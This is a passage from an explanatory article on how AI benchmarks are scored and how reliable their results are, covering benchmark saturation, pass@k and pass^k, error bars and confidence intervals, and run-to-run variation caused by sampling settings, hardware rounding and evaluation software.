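AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, largely took their place. The Mathematical Association of America holds two sessions a year with 15 problems each, which gives evaluators 30 new problems annually. Every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so marking is simple and a random guess has only about a one in a thousand chance of being correct. The disadvantage is that there are so few problems that each is worth 3.3 percentage points of a year's score.

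FrontierMath is much harder. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can reason and run Python before submitting its answer, which must be a Python function that returns the result. This lets it submit an object too complicated to type out, such as a long symbolic expression, in a form that software can compare. A correct answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, including failure to submit within the million-token limit. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

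In short programming tests, a model is given a problem description and writes a program, which passes if it gives the right results on a set of test cases. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from three competition websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Each problem has a publication date, so an evaluator can leave out those published before a model's training cutoff.

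In an agentic test, the agent receives an instruction and an environment, such as a folder of files, a command line or a set of business applications. The output is whatever the agent has changed or produced when it stops. SWE-bench involves repairing software, and Terminal-Bench involves working at a command line. Both use test programs to check the result.

In AutomationBench, another test in the Artificial Analysis index, agents carry out office procedures in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. Software checks the final state of the applications for completed objectives and broken guardrails, which are rules about what the agent must not do. The score for a task is the share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent broke any guardrail. An agent that completes three of four objectives gets 75%, but it gets zero if it also breaks a guardrail by sending a confidential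 file to a customer.

Some agentic tasks have no final state that a program can check. AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks, with source files such as Slack messages, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The agent produces reports or other files, which language models judge against a list of criteria and compare with other agents' work for quality of analysis and presentation.

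### Tests with generated answers saturate too

AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath to solving nearly all of it in under two years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score rose from 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3, to 40.7% by the end of the year. When GPT-5.4 Pro held the record at 50%, Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that the benchmark's makers expected saturation within a year or two. Saturation came within months, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% by the end of that year.

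Part of the last jump may come from corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong, so corrections can raise scores without any improvement in the models. Scores from before and after June are not directly comparable. Even so, a score of 94% leaves little room to distinguish between the best models.

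Scores on programming and agentic tests have also risen quickly. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder test of competition programming, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that. On OSWorld, which consists of simple tasks on a computer desktop, Epoch AI recorded a rise from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take humans. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), models were saturating METR's tasks as well by early 2026.

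The multiple-choice GPQA Diamond stayed in the Artificial Analysis index longer than several of the newer tests. Artificial Analysis removed AIME 2025 after about five months, eight months before it removed GPQA. IFBench, in which models write text under precise instructions, lasted ten months before Artificial Analysis removed it as saturated. Removing the answer options can make a set of questions harder, but better models can still saturate the benchmark.

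A saturated test may still contain questions that strong models get wrong. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a GSM8K problem, something of a trick question, that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed in May 2026. Such failures contradict claims that models never make mistakes, but they are too rare to be useful for ranking models.

The same article says that reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. It calls this design obsolete and proposes dropping at least one of these features. Evaluators can add images, set much longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or pose problems that no human has solved. In one test with images, Epoch AI's staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and had models find the step in the manual where each part first appears.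 The best models scored about 40%.

Epoch AI has built tests from unsolved problems. Its *AI in math* lists a collection from January 2026 and FrontierMath Erdős from September. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026 and written in the proof-checking language Lean. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. There is no reference answer that could leak or be wrong, but a low score is hard to interpret because nobody knows beforehand how many of the problems could feasibly be solved.

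Benchmarks that accept hard-to-grade answers leave models plenty of room to improve, for now. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long professional documents, and a task counts only if the answer meets every criterion experts wrote for it. The best score in September 2026 was 33.2%. A language model grades the answers, so the scores also depend on its judgement.

### What multiple choice is still good for

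Rating options by probability takes little compute. *From Understanding to Generation* counts one pass through the model per option, compared with one per token for a written answer. Agentic tests cost far more to run than either. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an average cost per task of $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, and models spent between 1.5 and 13.5 minutes writing per task.

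Multiple choice no longer saves money when a model reasons before it chooses a letter, because the model writes out its reasoning in either format. Chandak and colleagues found that a benchmark with free answers marked by a second language model was no more expensive to run than a multiple-choice one, so cost is a weak reason to keep the options when testing finished models.

Cost matters more during pretraining, when developers test many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of how to test base models, used roughly 18,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. For multiple-choice tasks, its software computed the probability of each option both with the question and without it. Evaluators can then score an option by the difference

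log P(option | question) − log P(option)

which corrects for phrases that are likely in any context. A stock phrase may have a high probability after the question, but if it has the same probability without the question, its score is zero.

Base models also struggle to write answers because they have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scores each full option as a continuation of the question. This method needs no worked examples in the prompt, whereas getting a base model to answer with a letter usually takes a few.

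A developer choosing between two sets of training data usually trains a small model on each, and hopes that the data that produces the better small model will also produce the better large one. The benchmark has to detect a real difference between the small models despite random fluctuations in their scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, measured which benchmarks are useful for such comparisons.

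Heineman and colleagues define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. Suppose a group of models scores between 20% and 30%, with an average of 25%, and a typical model's score varies by 1 point between checkpoints. The signal is 10/25 = 0.4, the noise is 1/25 = 0.04, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models correctly predicted the ranking of larger ones.

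For models with a billion parameters, MMLU had a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.8, compared with 1.2 for GSM8K and 2.0 for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Small models solve so few of the generative problems that most of the variation in their scores is random. Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two billion-parameter models would score higher. Their predictions were right 89% of the time on MMLU but 46% of the time on GSM8K, no better than chance.

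They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte:

−log₂ P(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

For the three-byte answer "417", a probability of 1/512 gives 9/3 = 3 bits per byte, and a probability of 1/8 gives 1. A model that improves from 1/512 to 1/8 would probably still write a wrong answer, so its accuracy wouldn't change, but its bits per byte would fall. Measuring bits per byte raised the ratio to 7.0 on GSM8K, 41.8 on MBPP and 35.9 on MMLU. Predictions of which model would be better on GSM8K were now right 77% of the time.

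These results favour scoring by probability more than they favour multiple choice, because bits per byte can be calculated from the correct answer alone. Written answers do not always give noisy scores at this scale. TriviaQA, in which models write short factual answers, had a ratio of 27.9 under its usual scoring, nearly three times that of MMLU.

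## Repeated runs, small tests and error bars

A model that writes its answers can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, so evaluators have to decide how many runs to do and how to combine the results, and then estimate how far off the combined score could still be.

### Combining several runs

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The share of questions a model gets right in one run estimates this probability, and averaging over several runs gives a better estimate. Developers often include the number of runs in the metric's name, so "avg@64" means pass@1 averaged over 64 runs.

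Majority voting also uses several runs, but it marks only the most common answer to each question. Suppose a model answers the pencil question ten times and gives the correct answer, 417, in three of them. If the seven wrong answers are all different, 417 wins the vote and the model gets full marks. If four of them are 408, it gets none. Averaging the ten runs gives 0.3 in both cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that averaging leaves a model's expected score unchanged while voting shifts it, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

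Two other measures describe what happens when a model gets k attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use the standard estimators for a question on which c of m runs succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With three successes in ten runs, pass@1 is 0.30. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten runs. In 21 of them both runs failed, and in 3 both succeeded, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53 and pass^2 is 3/45 = 0.07. Evaluators calculate these values for each question and then average over the benchmark. (Putting 0.30 into 1 − (1 − p)² gives 0.51 instead. That shortcut comes out too low on average, because squaring a noisy estimate introduces a bias.)

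Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@k and pass^k. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks, and another has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first also has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 50%, while the second has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. Pass@k suits work in which failed attempts do little harm and successes can be recognised, for example by a program that checks proofs. Pass^k is more relevant to an agent that handles customers' bookings.

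Pass@k needs many runs to be reliable. If k is 10 and the model attempts each question 10 times, a single lucky success raises a question's score from 0 to 1. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports that rankings are unstable when there are few runs, and proposes instead estimating each model's probability of success, with a range around the estimate. If the method treats all values as equally likely at the start, it ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the main benefit is the range.

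### Run noise and the choice of questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts. The first is run noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. The second comes from the choice of questions, because the benchmark's makers could have written equally suitable ones that might have been easier or harder for the model.

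For N independent questions with m runs each, where pᵢ is the model's probability of solving question i, the variance of the score is

[Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / m] / N

and its square root is the standard error. Take a test of 30 questions, which is one year's AIME, and a model with an even chance on every question. Var(pᵢ) is then zero and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25, so the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for one run and 1.1 points for 64.

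Real tests mix easy and hard questions. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model still averages 50%, but Var(pᵢ) is 1/12 and the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 1/6. The two models have the same standard error after one run but very different ones after 64.

| Runs per question | Standard error, all questions at 0.5 | Standard error, probabilities spread from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
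| 1 | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.3 |

The first term in the brackets does not contain m, so it shrinks only with more questions, not with more runs. In Wang's example, two models answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model gave the same answers on every run, the second would not be reliably better, because the number correct would typically vary by about 5 with a different set of 100 questions.

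An evaluator can easily understate this error by accident. Thirty questions with 64 runs each produce 1,920 answers, and treating them as independent results gives a standard error of 1.1 points. In the mixed case above, the correct figure is nearly five times as large. Miller advises averaging the runs for each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

Sometimes the choice of questions doesn't matter. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with a published list of questions, and important open problems that people want solved for their own sake. FrontierMath Erdős arguably belongs in this group. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability, though, so both terms matter. The formula treats the questions as a random sample from everything the makers could have asked. Nobody chooses AIME problems that way, so the result is an approximation.

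### Seeds and temperature on small mathematics tests

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws, so changing it gives a new run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on AIME 2024 (30 problems) and the AMC 2023 competition (40 problems). The upper figure is hard to accept as a standard deviation, because with independent answers to 30 questions, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed about 9.1 points. It may be the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

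Results from Nvidia suggest a figure near the lower end. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points for averages of 16, 32 and 64 runs. Run noise falls with the square root of the number of runs, so these correspond to roughly 6 or 7 points for a single run, or about two problems. None of these figures includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which the variance formula puts at about 5 points for a model that scores around 70%. That is much larger than the 0.7 points of run noise left after 64 runs.

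Several research groups had taken a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained it further by trial and error, and published higher AIME scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that these gains all fell within the spread of the original model's runs. This comparison is a little unfair to groups that had averaged 16, 32 or 64 runs, because an average varies much less than a single run. Their retests provide stronger evidence. When they tested the models under identical conditions, many scores dropped substantially, leaving little or no significant gain over the original. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, which would cut the noise between runs from 6 or 7 points to about 2.

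Temperature also affected the scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a model's accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Varying top_p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens from the draw, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable results. The best temperature varies by model, however. Liu and colleagues saw a slight effect in the other direction for one of their models, whose score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% at a temperature of 0.6 to 45.4% at 1.0.

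Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore suggest using each model's best temperature. That is reasonable if the evaluator chooses the temperature using separate questions. An evaluator who instead tries 11 equally good settings on the test itself, with 2 points of noise in each score, and reports the highest score will overstate the model's performance by about 3 points on average.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so each probability becomes either 0 or 1. Run noise disappears, but Var(pᵢ) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. On 30 questions the standard error is back at 9.1 points, and extra runs can no longer reduce it. The average score can change too. If the probabilities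 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the model averages 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero.

If a question needs no written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer, instead of sampling an answer and marking it right or wrong. This removes run noise without changing the expected score. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, the variance is two-thirds lower than with a single sampled answer.

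### Repeated runs of agents

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, averaged 31.4% in one combination, but a developer who ran it once could have reported a score as low as 28.8% or as high as 32.4%.

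The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, far below those on AIME, mainly because there are many more tasks. The choice of tasks adds a comparable amount of uncertainty. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with the second scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the variance formula, the choice of tasks also contributes about 1.5 points, so the combined standard error of one run is 2.1 points.

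Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable, because of how the hardware and software work. The standard deviation was never lower at zero than at the model's recommended temperature, and in several combinations it was higher. Some average scores did change. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with the first scaffold, while Devstral-2, a larger model, stayed at about 64%.

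Runs of the same task usually diverged almost at once. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at its usual temperature and 56 at temperature zero. After that token, each run continues from different text, which changes the probabilities of everything that follows. In one task, an agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One searched a single file and later put the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, which is plausible, but their experiment did not vary task length. Many early differences are only in wording and do not affect the result.

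Retrying helped these agents a lot. With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five, but only 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2 with the first scaffold was more consistent, scoring 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures. A company that lets an agent change its code without checking the results should care more about the share of tasks solved in all five attempts than the share solved in a single attempt.

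### Generated and related questions

Scores on a benchmark that generates its own questions seem much more stable. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built a program that writes logic problems about invented things. New facts arrive one at a time, and the model has to revise its conclusions. They tested eight models on 20 separately generated sets of questions. Differences between models and conditions accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. For five of the eight models, the standard deviation was below 4% of the average score.

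This differs less from the agent results than it appears. For a model that scores 80%, 4% of the average is 3.2 points, more than any standard deviation Bjarnason and colleagues found. The 95% figure is high partly because the models were so unequal, with overall accuracies from 46% to more than 78%, and it is little evidence of whether the benchmark can separate two similar models. The test was more demanding in one respect, because each set contained new questions. The variation therefore includes some of the error from the choice of questions, which rerunning SWE-bench leaves out. But the test covers only questions the generator can produce, and Sadhu and colleagues used the generator's easy settings for this check.

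A generator can supply any number of questions, but questions from the same template add less information than unrelated ones, because a model that can solve one version can probably solve the next. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills them in many ways. A small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 questions from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten questions from each of ten templates. The ordinary calculation gave 95% intervals of about the same width in both cases, but with ten templates the intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

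For V questions from each source, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar results are within a source. On GSM-Symbolic ρ was about 0.74, so ten questions per template give a factor of 2.8. (The observed factor was 3.5, because 100 templates were a large part of the limited supply, which made that sample unusually stable.) SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 Python projects, but ρ there was only about 0.04. Forty tasks picked at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 40 tasks from two projects gave 9.0. Evaluators who run a small part of SWE-bench to save money should worry more about having 40 tasks than about which projects they come from.

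Older benchmarks have related questions too. Miller found that accounting for these relationships tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages.

### Comparing two models

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels out when their scores are compared. To benefit from this, an evaluator has to compare the models question by question, which is called a paired comparison.

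Suppose two models take a 30-question test once each. Questions that both solve or both miss don't help show which is better. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solves any remaining question. With five such questions, one model or the other would solve all five by chance 6% of the time. With six, this would happen 3% of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, the higher-scoring model therefore needs a lead of at least six questions, or 20 percentage points, even if it solves every question the other solves.

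Wang measured how much pairing and averaging over repeated runs help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without either, the difference between two models scoring around 50% must be 11 points to be significant. Either one alone lowers this to about 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that run noise was usually larger than the remaining error from the choice of questions, so extra runs are worthwhile when comparing models.

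Readers can check many published comparisons with a rule of thumb from the same work. When two models take the same test once each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is either model's accuracy and N is the number of questions. The top two MMLU-Pro scores from Artificial Analysis are 89.8% and 89.5%. If both runs used every question, the standard error is about 0.28 points, so the 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

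An evaluator can also work out beforehand how many runs a comparison needs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number for each agent as

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to be detected. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. This covers run noise only. After 36 runs each, a developer may know that one agent is better on these 500 tasks without knowing whether it would be better on 500 others.

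Miller's version of the calculation includes both parts. For 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller finds that the smallest difference a test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one run of each model to 7.5 points with ten. (The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12. Correcting this gives 12.9 and 6.8 points.) Even with unlimited runs, the corrected figure would be 5.7 points. Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, which is unrealistic for tests whose tasks take experts days to write.

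### Which interval to use

The most common 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies to check how often such intervals contain the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, built by repeatedly resampling the existing results, were also too narrow.

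A shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is small compared with the errors from treating repeated runs or related questions as independent. The formula fails more seriously when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets 30 out of 30, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. At 28 out of 30, the interval runs from 84% to 102%.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With p̂ for the observed score and z = 1.96, its limits are

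[p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

The 95% Wilson interval is 89% to 100% for 30 correct answers out of 30, and 79% to 98% for 28 out of 30. A simple Bayesian method works about as well. It treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand, so after S correct answers out of N, the true accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than it needs to be.

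| Situation | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
| One run, up to a few hundred independent questions | Wilson or beta |
| One run, thousands of independent questions | Score ± 1.96 standard errors |
| Several runs per question | Average the runs for each question, then use the standard error of those averages |
| Many groups of related questions | Clustered standard error, which allows for similarity within groups |
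| Few groups of related questions | A Bayesian model of the groups, or Qiu's factor with ρ taken from earlier results |
| Two models on the same questions | Paired interval, in a Bayesian version if the test is small |
| Two models, only total scores known | Bayesian interval for the difference |

Qiu shows that when a test's tasks come from only a few groups, its own results are not enough to set error bars. When all 40 tasks came from one SWE-bench project, intervals made by resampling projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Results from ten earlier agents usually gave a good enough value of ρ.

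Small agentic tests often produce scores near zero, where the choice of interval matters most. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 106 long office tasks in real business software. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed four of them (3.8%) and GPT-5.5 completed two (1.9%), so the twofold difference in scores comes from only two tasks. The Wilson intervals are 1.5% to 9.3% and 0.5% to 6.6%, while the usual formula would give GPT-5.5 an impossible lower limit of −0.7%. On a second score that credits partly finished tasks, the two models were almost level, at 43.9% and 43.8%. Taking the best of three attempts raised that second score by about 8 points on average for the four models that Shi and colleagues ran repeatedly.

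## Hardware, software and token limits

The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran at temperature zero still varied from run to run because of the way computers add numbers.

### How rounding changes the text

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. So the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three decimal digits of precision, compared with about seven for the 32-bit format, float32.

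A model performs many additions to generate each token. A graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums into parts, adds up each part separately and then combines the results. How a sum is divided depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, the number of requests the software processes together. Changing any of these can change the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the model's probabilities.

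Sources disagree about why the order of addition changes on the same machine. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to parallel threads that run in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quotes and rejects that explanation. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, and normally no step in running a language model depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The batch size does vary, because a server groups requests that arrive together, so the way it adds up one person's numbers depends on how many other people are using it. For commercial services, where users have no control over the load, the batch-size explanation is more convincing.

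Such small errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model's two most probable next tokens were "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero, this swap made the two texts diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

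Rounding has much less effect when an evaluator scores fixed options in one pass. In Yuan and colleagues' bfloat16 tests, the probability of the leading token typically varied by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points between hardware settings. A multiple-choice answer changes only if the top two options are about that close, and there is no later text for the change to affect. A written answer can have thousands of tokens, and rounding could change any of them. If rounding changes one token in 1,000, a single-letter answer has a 99.9% chance of staying the same, while a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

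### Twelve hardware settings, three precisions

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and three sets of LiveCodeBench problems. They used 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each setting in bfloat16, float32 and float16, another 16-bit format slightly more precise than bfloat16. The table gives the standard deviation of AIME accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points.

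| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The length of the answers varied even more. For the first model in the table, the number of tokens written for the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens in bfloat16 and zero in float32. For the two models without reasoning training, the standard deviation was about 210 and 120 tokens in bfloat16. Studies that claim to shorten a model's reasoning by a few thousand tokens therefore need more than one run per problem. On the other benchmarks, some differences remained in float32, but the standard deviation of accuracy stayed below 0.8 points.

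The 9.15-point figure comes from only 12 runs of 30 problems, and it depends heavily on the hardware. It was 5.4 points among the six settings with A100 GPUs and 11.8 among the six with L40S GPUs. Together, the 12 runs varied about as much as you would expect from 12 independent random attempts at 30 problems. So long chains of thought in bfloat16 still varied from run to run at temperature zero, though the source of the noise was less obvious.

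A repeatable score can still be a poor estimate of what a model can do. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B always took the most likely next token, it scored 43.3% in all six A100 settings in float32 and between 36.7% and 53.3% in bfloat16. When Yuan and colleagues instead sampled 64 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7, its average was between 53% and 56% at every precision. The float32 score was about 11 points below the sampled average. Part of that gap may be a real disadvantage of always taking the top token, and part may be chance, because the float32 score reflects only one attempt at each problem.

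Yuan and colleagues also argue that evaluators who sample need more runs in bfloat16 than in float32. Their AIME results for this model provide little support for that. Averages of 16 runs had a standard deviation across settings of 1.7 points in bfloat16 and 1.2 in float32, but averages of 64 runs had 0.4 in bfloat16 and 0.7 in float32. Fresh random draws would produce differences of roughly this size at any precision. Rounding can make a run diverge from its earlier text even with a fixed seed, which amounts to a new draw, but averaging many runs reduces this noise along with other variation between runs. Their advice fits this reading. They recommend sampling several times and reporting error bars if the computing budget allows, and using float32 for a single run at temperature zero.

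### What exact repetition costs

Float32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to float32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full float32 and gave the same AIME score in all six settings they tried. It may not be faster than full float32, because the arithmetic is still 32-bit.

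Thinking Machines Lab keeps the low precision and fixes the order of addition instead. Its software splits each sum the same way whatever the batch size, even when another split would be faster. With this software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fixed-order software. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary software.

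LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster way to get repeatable outputs from SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The average slowdown was 34%, but Thinking Machines Lab tested on different texts, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. In 50 trials with varying batches, the ordinary software produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the new version produced the same output every time. At release, it could split a model across at most two GPUs and did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that methods of this type slow down all requests, including those that don't need repeatable outputs.

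Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different type of GPU or software version may still change the result even when the order of arithmetic operations is fixed. Using float32 nearly eliminated these differences too, but it required more computing resources. Outsiders can't apply either fix when they test a closed model through its developer's service, because the developer chooses the number format and the batches.

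### Clusters, frameworks and prompts

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. They averaged each AIME 2024 score over several seeds, but the averages still differed between clusters by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and up to 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. With ten runs per cluster, each average would still have about 2 points of noise, and the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by nearly 5 points by chance. The hardware may therefore account for only a small part of these differences.

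They also compared two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, on one machine with the same settings and seeds. Frameworks can differ in how they phrase the prompt, run the model and find the answer in its text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. The S1.1-7B gap is little more than one problem in 30, averaged over three runs, and could easily be noise. Even so, a gap that size would reorder several of the models in their comparison.

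Prompt wording had a clearer effect. Developers train chat models with a template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested questions in the template with a mathematics instruction, in the template without the instruction, and on their own. Models trained to follow instructions did best with both the template and the instruction, and worst with the question alone. Some base models may do better without a template, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison.

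Prompt wording matters less for recent reasoning models, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, each with different wording and with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeating the test with one unchanged program produced a similar spread, which is unsurprising with only 198 questions.

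### One open model, many hosts

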